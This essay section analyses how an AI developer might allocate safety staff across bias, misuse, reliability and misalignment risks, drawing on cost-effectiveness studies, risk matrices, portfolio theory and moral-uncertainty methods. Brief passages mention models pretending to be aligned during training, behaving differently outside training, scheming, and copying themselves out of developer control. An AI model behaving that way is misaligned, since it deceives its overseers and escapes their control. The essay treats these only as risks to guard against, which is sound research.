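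### Shared work, paying customers and minimum sizes

In the example each person works on one risk. When work reduces several risks, as better isolation of a model under test does, the developer should add up the reductions. Suppose an isolation engineer is 60 per cent as effective against misuse and misalignment as a specialist in either. In the original division a specialist removes 1.6 points from one risk. The isolation engineer removes about 0.95 from each of the two, or 1.9 in all, and is the better hire. But the heads of the misuse and misalignment teams are each responsible for one risk, so each would rather have a specialist, and neither will fund isolation unless someone above them adds up the benefits.

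Reliability raises a different complication because customers already pay for it. A company whose coding agent keeps breaking things loses sales, so its product teams will fix many faults without the safety budget. If they do the work of 30 safety staff, the loss from reliability failure starts at 33 points rather than 150, and the best division of the 100 safety staff becomes 30 on bias, 44 on misuse, 9 on reliability and 17 on misalignment. Those nine people achieve less than they seem to if product teams cut back whenever safety staff take over some of their work. But customers mainly pay to avoid errors that they notice and that hurt them. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient who may never have chosen the model, so work on errors like that may still need the safety budget.

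The rule can also fail when a project has no effect below a certain size. In the example with the original losses, if misalignment work achieved nothing until 20 people were doing it, and was as effective as before from then on, the nine people in the original division would be wasted and the total loss would be 145. The loss would be 132 with nobody on misalignment and everyone reassigned to the other risks, and about 132 with the full 20, so either choice is sensible and better than the compromise between them. A manager who added one person at a time and checked for results would never find the second option, because the first 19 hires would have no effect. When work is effective only in large blocks, the developer has to compare whole plans instead of single additions.

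Some safety work also makes models more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. At the original best division, the last person assigned to misalignment removes 1.6 points of loss. If that person's methods also help to build a stronger model that raises every remaining loss by 1 per cent, this adds back 1.3 points. The net gain is then only 0.3 points, and it would disappear if the increase were 1.25 per cent.

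The economist Gan (2026) models a related problem in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, in which a developer divides its computing power among safety research, customers and research into stronger AI. In the simulations, a regulator lost little by committing to fixed shares before knowing how well safety research worked, unless that research also advanced capability. Such research changes how much delay and loss of customer services an allocation causes, so learning about it changes which allocations keep those losses within what the regulator can accept. These results come from an assumed scenario, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed in the main case, and are not forecasts.

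Finally, adding up losses assumes that each harm still matters if another one happens. That assumption fails for human extinction, since nobody can die in both an engineered pandemic and an AI takeover. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out how best to divide effort when the aim is to survive several independent risks. The chances of surviving each risk multiply together, so a gain of a given size matters more where the current chance is lower. If humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, raising the first to 9 per cent gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent. Raising the second to 80 per cent instead gives 3.2 per cent, although that gain is eight times as large in percentage points.

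The principle of equal marginal returns still holds, but the return is now the proportional rise in the chance of survival. When each risk is only a few per cent likely, the proportional rise is almost the same as the absolute rise.

People's intuitions about this are poor. In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three existential risks. Participants rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce more easily, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Wording that emphasised the chance of survival did not correct this. Safety managers might do better than these members of the public, who were doing a 15-minute task. But a manager who splits staff evenly because it feels prudent could be making the same mistake.

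### What American life-saving programmes lose by ignoring the rule

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from dividing a safety budget poorly comes from health and safety spending in the United States. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Graham and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures, including vaccinations, car safety and controls on toxic chemicals, and compared their costs per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

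Tengs and Graham then took the 185 measures with national figures and asked experts how fully the country was carrying out each one. Tengs summarised the results in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the NCPA, an American think tank. Each year, the measures cost about $21.4 billion and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1,230,000. The researchers equated the difference to some 60,000 more lives saved a year. They found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and how fully the country used it.

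Moving a small amount of money between programs could save many years of life. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from emission control to screening would cover the 20 per cent of black newborns who were not being screened and save 192 years of life annually.

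Tengs also tested four ways of spending $210 million on ten of the measures:

| How the money is divided | Years of life saved annually |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most years of life first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Measures affecting the most people first | 8,999 |
| Most cost-effective measures first | 9,325 |

Choosing projects by cost-effectiveness worked best. It did less than 4 per cent better than choosing them by the number of people affected, and 22 per cent better than existing practice. How much a better rule helps evidently depends on which projects are on the list.

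The claim of 60,000 lives became famous in American politics and drew a detailed attack from the law professor Heinzerling (2002). *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse* found that the EPA had never implemented 79 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Tengs had testified that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as entirely unused, so at least 59 of those 79 must have been counted as partly in use. Heinzerling argued that the researchers had therefore reallocated money that nobody was spending.

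Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some firms might be taking such measures without being legally required to. Heinzerling thought this implausible for controls that cost a firm millions and mostly benefit other people. The dispute matters for AI safety because what a safety budget achieves depends on what the company would have done without it. If Heinzerling is right, a developer will probably fix faults that annoy its customers, but may do little unprompted about unfairness to job applicants, who are not its customers.

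Some measures also appeared on the list several times with very different costs, such as emission controls at phosphorus plants, which appeared five times. The researchers counted only years of human life, so they left out non-fatal illness and damage to nature. They also discounted future years by 5 per cent annually. Heinzerling pointed out that at that rate, a billion deaths in 500 years matter less than one death today. A developer that discounted at that rate would give almost no weight to the loss of distant generations, and that loss is a large part of some people's case for work on catastrophic misalignment.

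These problems seriously weaken the figure of 60,000, but Heinzerling could not establish how far it would fall because the researchers had not published which measures they treated as implemented. The wide spread in cost-effectiveness is easier to believe, because Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, had already found striking differences among 57 life-saving programmes. They also found that the money value assigned to a life, within a broad range, usually made no difference to which policies were worthwhile. When one option is thousands of times cheaper than another, a rough unit is enough to compare them. But all these programmes were meant to save lives, and researchers could estimate how many, whereas nobody can yet put a comparable figure on a year of work against hidden aims.

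### Risk matrices and priority scores

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a table with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each risk goes into a cell whose colour, often green, yellow or red, gives its priority. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has made the main case against this practice.

Suppose a developer calls any chance above 10 per cent "high" and any loss above $100 million "severe", and colours a risk red on its risk matrix only if it exceeds both thresholds. A risk with an 11 per cent chance of costing $110 million is red. A risk with a 9 per cent chance of costing $1 billion is yellow. The expected losses are $12.1 million and $90 million, so the yellow risk is more than seven times as large.

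Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that such errors are built into the method. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and it can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. Two people may also put the same risk in different cells, because rating the severity of an uncertain outcome requires judgment. Cox's most serious warning is that when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks, from small gaps in hiring advice to a lasting loss of control, fit this pattern rather well.

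Matrices and simple scores leave out the cost and effectiveness of reducing a risk, so estimating its size more precisely would not solve the whole problem. In Cox's simulations in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (2012), funding risks in order of simple scores, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved as little as 60 per cent of the best possible reduction in risk. Ranking projects by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 per cent, except with the smallest budgets. The simulated projects did not affect one another, which favours any kind of ranking.

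Even a good ranking of projects can mislead when the projects overlap. Suppose one monitoring tool would remove 10 points of loss and a second would remove 9, but the second catches nearly all the same attacks, so together they would remove 11. A third project would remove only 5, from unrelated failures. A developer that can fund two projects and works down the list will choose both monitoring tools, although the first tool and the third project would remove 15. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, shows that priority lists conflict with choosing the best set of projects when the benefits are uncertain and correlated.

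Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that risk matrices can mislead, especially when inexperienced or biased people use them. He defends them because they keep a workshop on track and provoke discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. That is a fair reason to draw a matrix, but it doesn't justify using the matrix's colours to decide how many people each team gets.

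The format is popular in AI as well. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* presents expert judgements of 24 AI risks as a heatmap of severity and likelihood. It gives the probability of each of five levels of severity instead of forcing each risk into a single cell. Users can also compare the judgements with and without "pragmatic mitigations" to see how much the experts expect those measures to reduce severity. This comparison is closer to what a developer needs because it estimates the effect of acting on a risk. The developer would still need to know what the measures cost and how much difference another ten people would make.

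### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time, often judge problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. With careful definitions, the three factors multiply to give the marginal return:

(harm prevented ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ one more person) = harm prevented by one more person

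In the original example, solving one percentage point of the misuse problem prevents 2 points of loss. With 37 people already working on misuse, adding one increases effort by 2.7 per cent, and each 1 per cent increase solves about 0.29 percentage points of the problem. One more person therefore prevents 2 × 0.29 × 2.7 ≈ 1.6 points of loss, the same marginal return as before.

In practice people usually give each factor a rough score, and the equation no longer holds. Neglectedness causes the most trouble. The formula fails for problems nobody works on, because the first person to start is an infinite percentage increase. A problem may also be neglected for good reason, for instance because small efforts achieve nothing. And anyone who judges tractability by what the next person could do has already accounted for how many people work on the problem, so adding points for neglectedness counts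 that twice.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used two of the three factors to rank 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They asked experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two average scores to get a measure of "promise" with a maximum of 25. Leaving out neglectedness probably did little to weaken the ranking, because the second question was about extra money.

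Research on forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons followed at 20.22, then tests for deception and scheming at 20.19 and monitoring of AI agents at 19.70. Theoretical work on machine learning ranked near the bottom.

The order of the top areas depends on very few answers. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, but only 53 took part, and each rated only the areas they knew. Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it 5. If one had given it 4, the area would have dropped to third. One respondent worried that better forecasting of abilities would help people build stronger models, which might cancel the safety benefit. The survey ended in March 2025, so the scores predate a lot of progress in AI.

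Like severity marks out of ten, these scores understate large differences, since no area can appear more than 25 times as promising as another. Among the life-saving measures, sickle cell screening was about 23,000 times as cost-effective as emission control at phosphorus plants. If safety projects vary anything like as much, areas scoring 21 and 17 could differ far more than their scores suggest in how much harm the same effort would prevent. The survey is also a poor guide to how much effort bias deserves, because most unfair decisions harm one applicant at a time and so fall below its threshold for severe harm.

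It is more informative about how large a programme must be to make progress. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and preventing models from copying themselves out of a developer's control scored 4.00 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues think several such areas need larger programmes lasting many years. A low tractability score, which reflects what $10 million could do, is therefore weak evidence about what $200 million could do.

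*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the security company Irregular, lists the ten most important areas of work separately from the ten most cost-effective. The most cost-effective are basic tools that the whole field could share, such as assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. Many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out, and tend to need governments, several institutions or deep technical research. A developer with ten people to assign would learn more from the cost-effectiveness list. If it can join others in a project too large for any one company, it should also look at the importance list.

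## Spreading effort when nobody knows how large a risk is

In the example with 100 staff, the best division depended on the loss from misalignment if no one works on it, which nobody knows. A manager who has to decide without knowing this will often spread people across several risks, for four reasons that can lead to different divisions. Returns may diminish as a team grows. Similar projects may fail together, so a second one would add little protection. The manager may be unsure of the facts, such as how likely a model is to have hidden aims. The manager may also be unsure how much different harms matter, such as how bad unfair treatment is compared with a death.

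Diminishing returns are a reason to spread effort even without uncertainty, which is why the original example assigned people to all four risks although every loss was known. Only the chance that efforts fail together resembles an investor's problem of choosing shares, although people use the word "portfolio" for all four reasons to spread effort.

### Projects that fail together

Investors hold many shares so that a loss on one may coincide with a gain on another. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz, in *Portfolio Selection*, pointed out that this cannot remove all the risk, because shares tend to rise and fall together. Portfolio theory measures risk by variance, which is larger the more widely the possible results spread around their average. If a developer gives a share w of a budget to project A and the rest to project B, the variance of the combined result is

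w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

where a and b are the standard deviations of the two projects (roughly, how far the result would typically fall from its average if that project had the whole budget). The correlation r runs from −1, when the projects always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together.

Suppose either project would remove 10 points of loss on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the developer splits the budget equally. The variance is then 18 + 18r, where r is the correlation between the projects' results. Splitting leaves the standard deviation at 6 if the correlation is 1, but reduces it to 4.2 if the correlation is 0 and to zero if it is −1. The average is 10 points in every case. Adding more projects has limited effect when their results are positively correlated, as Markowitz (1976) stressed in *Markowitz Revisited*. If every pair of such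 projects had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would never fall below 4.2, however many the developer funded.

A safety team has no reason to want low variance for its own sake. A project that will remove either 10 or 30 points of loss has higher variance than one that is certain to remove 10, but it never does worse. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) makes a related point about Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he co-founded. An investor who loses everything is bankrupt, but a funder whose project does no good suffers no special penalty, so it can accept that risk for a chance of doing a great deal of good.

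That argument carries over to an AI developer only in part. A failed research project wastes only time and money, but a failed safeguard can let a disaster happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes, whereas most AI research tries to improve average performance. If a model passes 99.9 per cent of its tests, the 0.1 per cent it fails matters more to a claim that it is safe. A safety team therefore wants to reduce both the expected harm and the chance of disaster. Expected harm already counts disasters in proportion to their size, so anyone who gives them extra weight needs a further reason, such as that nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.

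Correlation matters most when several safeguards protect against the same disaster. Suppose there are two safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the disaster happens only if both fail. If r is the correlation between their failures, the chance of disaster is 0.01 + 0.09r. That is 1 per cent if they fail independently, 3.7 per cent if r is 0.3, and 10 per cent if they always fail together. If the disaster does 1,000 points of harm, the expected harm is 10, 37 or 100 points. Correlation therefore changes the average harm as well as the spread of results, whereas in the investor's case it changed only the spread.

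In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10 per cent, ten times the failure rate of a single safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time.

They then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three inexpensive ones share nearly all their weaknesses. These train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or under a weaker model's supervision. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing it. Two other techniques mostly cover each other's weaknesses. One has AI systems argue opposite sides of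 a question before a human judge, and the other alters the internal patterns that represent concepts such as honesty. Both could still fail if a model behaved well in training but badly in unfamiliar situations.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions to one that fails less often. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second that fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5 per cent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3 per cent chance. However, Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, and they assess whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely that is. A developer could use the comparison to choose between two alignment projects,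 but it would be little help in deciding how many people should work on bias.

### Two guesses about misalignment

Suppose now that the developer has 100 staff as before, and that the loss from misalignment with nobody working on it is equally likely to be 50 or 5,000 points. The losses from bias, misuse and reliability failure are still 100, 200 and 150, and about 14 people still halve any of the four. The developer must assign everyone before it learns which figure is right. The table compares five divisions by their regret in each case, meaning how much more loss they leave than the best division for that case:

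| Division | Bias | Misuse | Reliability | Misalignment | Regret if the loss is 50 | Regret if the loss is 5,000 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best if the loss is 50 | 23 | 37 | 31 | 9 | 0 | 2,882 | 1,705 |
| Equal teams | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 1,160 | 852 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 7 | 20 | 15 | 58 | 91 | 89 | 354 |
| Smallest expected loss | 3 | 17 | 12 | 68 | 129 | 20 | 338 |
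| Best if the loss is 5,000 | 0 | 14 | 8 | 78 | 174 | 0 | 351 |

If the loss from misalignment is equally likely to be 50 or 5,000 points, the best division of staff is the same as for a certain loss of 2,525, because each person removes the same fraction of the loss whatever its size. Assigning 68 people to misalignment therefore gives the smallest expected loss. This is much closer to the best number for a loss of 5,000, which is 78, than to the best number for a loss of 50, which is 9. If the true loss is 50, most of the 68 people are wasted, and the developer leaves 129 more points of loss than necessary. Assigning 9 people when the true loss is 5,000 would be more than twenty times as bad.

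Equal teams do very well if the loss is 50, but they leave the developer 1,160 points worse off if it is 5,000, so they are less cautious than they look. Their expected loss is two and a half times the lowest available. Even a manager who simply assumed a loss of 5,000 would have an expected loss only 13 points above the minimum.

A manager who can't put odds on the two cases might use minimax regret, which means choosing the division that makes the larger of the two regrets as small as possible. Moving people to misalignment raises the regret in the low case and lowers it in the high case. The two regrets are about equal with 58 people on misalignment, and the developer then falls at most about 91 points short of the best result in either case.

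People can use minimax regret without agreeing on the odds, but how good its answer is still depends on them. Assigning 58 people also minimises expected loss if the high case has a 25 per cent chance. If the chance were only 5 per cent, about 36 people would be best. The answer also depends on which cases are listed. Adding a third case, with a misalignment loss of 50,000, raises it from 58 to 87, even if everyone thinks the new case absurdly unlikely, so whoever draws up the list can largely decide the result. When people can give even rough odds, minimising expected loss seems the better rule, and a table of regrets remains a useful check on how badly each choice could turn out.

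These figures assume that work on misalignment is just as effective when the problem is large, which might not be true. Suppose there is a third case, as likely as each of the other two, in which misalignment causes 5,000 points of loss whatever anyone does. The problem is now worse on average, but the number of people who should work on it falls from 68 to 62, because in one case out of three they achieve nothing.

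### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a "portfolio approach" to this kind of uncertainty. The company wrote that making advanced AI safe might be anything from very easy to impossible, and divided that range into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and the main risks are larger versions of today's problems, such as toxic outputs and misuse. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves and so should not build one.

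Anthropic aimed to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, where it thought safety research was most likely to matter. It looked for where extra effort would help most, rather than spreading effort evenly across scenarios. In the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to collect evidence that safety techniques could not work and to warn the world. Research cannot reduce the loss directly in that case, but it may still persuade people to stop. That depends on others listening and the evidence arriving in time. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed.

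The statement is best read as a record of the company's thinking in March 2023. It gives no probabilities for its scenarios and no staff numbers. It also gives little guidance on how to divide people between bias and misalignment, since the scenarios differ mainly in how hard alignment is. At the time, Anthropic also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. It has since adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Karnofsky now works on its design there, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

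In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind prioritized research areas that already had empirical support or seemed necessary. It deferred some future risks, partly because work on them might prove infeasible or unnecessary. The company expected AI to improve without large sudden jumps, which would let it foresee the deferred risks before they caused harm and give it time to respond.

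The disagreement is about how much warning a developer will get. If it can move 50 people to misalignment work as soon as the risk proves to be large, it can safely start with only a few. But new staff need months to learn the work, and leaders can overlook a warning, as they did at OpenAI in 2026. A developer that defers a risk probably needs at least a small team working on it, so that somebody will know what the staff who join later should do.

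### When a tiny probability takes the whole budget

Minimising expected loss can produce strange results when one possible loss is enormous. In the earlier calculation, the deaths of everyone now alive came to $80,000 trillion. If each point in the staffing example represents $1 million, that is 80 billion points, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them adds 80,000 points of expected loss. All 100 staff should then work on misalignment, because even the hundredth would remove more loss than the first person on any other team. The same is true for any chance above about 1 in 2.7 million. A manager almost certain that no such catastrophe would happen would still have to assign nobody to bias, misuse or reliability.

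Philosophers call this "fanaticism". *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) illustrates it with a woman who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. She spends nearly all her time and money on their welfare anyway, because there are about ten billion billion of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not think she is clearly wrong, but most people would want a way to avoid doing the same.

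One reply is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk would achieve only about twice as much, so a funder should move on to other causes well before its money runs out. He accepted that this argument fails when one cause is better by orders of magnitude. The staffing example already includes diminishing returns, and a large enough loss still outweighs them. They leave people for the other risks only if useful work on misalignment runs out. If the developer could find nothing for a forty-first person to do, 60 people would be left for the other risks, but that could change as soon as somebody thought of a new project.

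A developer could also cap the loss it assigns to any outcome. With a cap of a million points, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count as one point of expected loss and would get no staff. But 100,000 deaths at $10 million each also come to a million points, so the developer would treat an attack that killed 100,000 people as no better than extinction. It could raise the cap until that seemed acceptable, but as the cap rose, the tiny chance of extinction would again have a large effect on the budget.

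Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, attribute to Nick Beckstead a more general argument that any way of avoiding bets on tiny chances of enormous benefits has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose one project is certain to prevent 1,000 points of loss, a second has a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a million, and a third has a 99.8 per cent chance of preventing a billion. Each later project has a slightly smaller chance of success and a benefit a thousand times larger, so each looks better than the one before. By the thousandth project, the chance of success is 0.1 per cent, and the series can continue in smaller steps. Somebody who rejects the last project must either refuse an enormous gain at some step because of a minute drop in probability, or accept that a chain of improvements can end in something worse.

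The third reply is that nobody should trust the tiny probability. No test or record supports a figure of one in a million for an event without precedent, and someone could just as easily have chosen one in a billion. Karnofsky argued that calculations based on such poorly grounded numbers should not override everything else, and judged that the causes he found plausible were probably of broadly similar value. Some philosophers go further and say that a reasonable person may assign zero probability to sufficiently outlandish possibilities.

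This is the most useful reply in practice, but it has to apply equally to every risk. A developer that ignored every probability without a track record behind it would also stop testing whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. Distrust is a reason to reduce a speculative estimate, but it doesn't determine by how much. The problem also affects some supporters of misalignment work more than others. A manager who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million and still assigns all staff to misalignment has to defend that choice. One who thinks the chance is 5 per cent is relying on an ordinary probability, and critics of that figure should dispute the evidence for it.

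### Doubt about what matters

A manager may be unsure how much unfair treatment matters compared with the risk of catastrophe, and better evidence would not resolve that. Suppose a developer has 20 new staff to divide between work on bias and work on misalignment. Its managers are 60 per cent confident in a "fairness view", on which only equal treatment of people alive today matters for this decision, and 40 per cent confident in a "catastrophe view", on which only preventing disaster matters. Both views are oversimplified, but they make it easier to compare methods of dividing the staff.

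The managers could follow the view they find most likely and put all 20 people on bias, but that ignores how much is at stake on the other view. They could instead multiply the stakes on each view by their confidence in it, as they would with expected loss. If the decision is a thousand times more important on the catastrophe view, all 20 people go to misalignment, even though the managers think that view is probably mistaken. This method also needs a scale that both views share, and fanaticism returns, since a view can determine the allocation if the stakes on it are high enough.

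Karnofsky's alternative was worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each set of beliefs and values that a funder finds highly plausible. One of his arguments is that returns diminish. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one is five times as good as each of the others, and giving a worldview ten times the money does only twice the good. Putting everything into the best one then achieves 10 units of good, while dividing the money equally achieves 14, with 5 from the best worldview and 1 from each of the other nine.

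He also imagined people with different values making a deal before they knew which of them would control most of the money. They might agree that this person would support the others' causes too. By his figures, that person would achieve half as much for their own cause, but everyone else would gain far more than that person lost.

The organisation, now named Coefficient Giving, still uses the method, but its *Worldview Diversification* mainly argues that some worldviews have no common scale. Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview. It offers no precise formula and accepts that this approach will not maximise impact by any single standard. For the 20 new staff, this means assigning some people to each risk.

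How much effort a developer puts into each risk should also depend on who else is working on it. This follows Karnofsky, who favoured causes where a funder could make an unusually large difference. Outsiders can do more of the work on bias than on misalignment, because bias research needs less access to unreleased models. That is a reason for the developer to put more effort into misalignment, though only the developer can correct the bias that outsiders find.

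The moral parliament is more definite. Bostrom (2009) sketched it as a metaphor that seemed to him roughly right, and Newberry and Ord worked it out more fully. Each moral view sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it, so the fairness view has 60 of 100 delegates and the catastrophe view has 40. The delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will choose the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so a view with very little support can't win by luck.

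Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the views as parties to a bargain and apply a standard solution from game theory. If B and C are the gains of the fairness and catastrophe views over what each would get without an agreement, the best option is the one that maximises

B^0.6 × C^0.4

where the exponents are the managers' confidence in each view. Suppose every person is equally useful, and a view that fails to reach agreement gets nobody. If x people work on bias, the formula becomes x^0.6 × (20 − x)^0.4, which is largest when x is 12. Multiplying all of one view's gains by a thousand leaves the answer at 12, so no view gets more by exaggerating its stakes.

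Here is how each method would divide the 20 staff. In the last column returns diminish, so that the first ten people on either risk achieve 70 per cent of what all 20 would:

| Method | Every person equally useful | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the most likely view | 20 on bias | 20 on bias |
| Weigh confidence by stakes, with the catastrophe view's a thousand times larger | 20 on misalignment | 20 on misalignment |
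| Worldview diversification | Some on each; no formula | Some on each; a stronger case for spreading |
| Moral parliament | Probably 20 on bias | Between 8 and 15 on bias, the rest on misalignment |
| Bargaining | 12 on bias, 8 on misalignment | 11 on bias, 9 on misalignment |

The parliament's answer changes because the delegates compromise only when both views gain from it. When each added person helps as much as the last, no division is better for both views than the lottery they expect, so they have no reason to make a deal and the 60 fairness delegates win the vote. With diminishing returns, putting ten people on each risk would give both views 70 per cent of what they want, compared with 60 and 40 per cent on average from the lottery.

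Both methods give different answers when decisions are made together than when they are made separately. Suppose the developer must also decide whether to hold back every model until it passes a bias audit. The audit matters most on the fairness view, and the 20 staff matter most on the catastrophe view. Bargaining over both at once would probably lead to a compulsory audit and most of the new staff working on misalignment, which resembles a minimum standard for bias. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a weakness of bargaining that the result depends on which decisions people choose to combine. Newberry and Ord acknowledge a similar problem for the parliament. They also acknowledge that, with three views and three projects, majorities may prefer the first project to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

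Bargaining has two further weaknesses. First, it rates a 12–8 split no higher than a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of putting all 20 people on bias and a 40 per cent chance of putting them all on misalignment. Most people who want to split a budget would not be equally happy to draw lots for all of it. Second, the result depends on what happens without an agreement. Suppose the developer already has 5 staff on bias and 15 on misalignment, and they stay there unless both sides agree to a change. Any change would benefit one side at the other's expense, so the staff stay where they are, however confident the managers are in the fairness view.

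In the 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one way of weighing confidence by stakes, which first adjusts the stakes on each view to a comparable range. In the published version of 2024, they called it an open question which was better. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores a version of bargaining that a company might find easier to use. Each view receives resources in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it, and the views can then bargain. The fairness view would start with 12 of the new staff and the catastrophe view with 8, and either could lend people to the other in return for something it wanted more, such as the audit.

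## When it pays to spend on finding out

So far the developer has had to assign its staff before learning how large each risk is. It could instead have some of them study the risks first, then divide the rest according to the findings. The study prevents no harm directly, so it is worthwhile only if its findings help the rest of the staff prevent more additional harm than the people doing the study would have prevented by working on the risks themselves.

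### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. Information is perfect if its source is always right, like the clairvoyant that Gross's *Value of Information* asks engineering students to imagine, and imperfect if its source is sometimes wrong.

To calculate the value of a study, the developer lists its possible results, finds the best choice after each one, and averages the expected outcomes of those choices, weighted by how likely each result is. It then compares that average with the outcome it would expect from its best choice without the study. Information has value in this sense only if some result would change the decision. If the developer would put 68 people on misalignment whatever a study found, the study has no value for that decision, however accurate or interesting it is.

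Ronald Howard worked this out in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its own costs could be anything from zero to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million (the dollar amounts are added here for illustration). The best bid is $1.25 million, with an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing its own costs in advance would raise that profit by only about $10,000. Knowing the lowest rival bid instead would raise it by about $281,000, because the company could bid just below it or stay out.

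The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain as the company's costs, but learning it is worth 27 times as much because, Howard explains, the company can do far more with that knowledge. The $10,000 is also the most that any real study of the company's costs could be worth, so the company shouldn't hire accountants to improve the estimate unless they charge much less.

### A study of the misalignment risk

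In the two-case example, the loss from misalignment with nobody working on it is equally likely to be 50 or 5,000 points, and the best division without a study leaves an expected loss of about 338 points. A perfect study would let the developer choose the best division for whichever case is true. That leaves 127 points of loss in the low case and 401 in the high case:

0.5 × 127 + 0.5 × 401 = 264

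338 − 264 = 74

The study is worth about 74 points, or about 19 of the 100 staff. With the other 81 working on the four risks, the expected loss is about 337 points, just below the 338 without a study. With only 80, it is about 342.

Now suppose the study is right only 80 per cent of the time, whichever case is true. After a "high" result, the chance of the high case rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the average untreated loss from misalignment is

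0.8 × 5,000 + 0.2 × 50 = 4,010

The best division then puts 75 people on misalignment and leaves an expected loss of 380 points. After a "low" result the average untreated loss is

0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 50 = 1,040

and the best division puts 55 people on misalignment and leaves 271 points. Each result is equally likely, so the expected loss is about 325 and the study is worth about 13 points, or three staff. It is worth so little because a "low" result still leaves a one in five chance of the high case, and the developer can't safely move many people away.

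| How often the study is right | Staff on misalignment after "high" | Staff on misalignment after "low" | Expected loss | Value in points | Most staff worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 | 68 | 338 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 71 | 65 | 337 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 80% | 75 | 55 | 325 | 13 | 3 |
| 95% | 77 | 36 | 297 | 41 | 10 |
| 99% | 78 | 19 | 275 | 63 | 16 |
| 100% | 78 | 9 | 264 | 74 | 19 |

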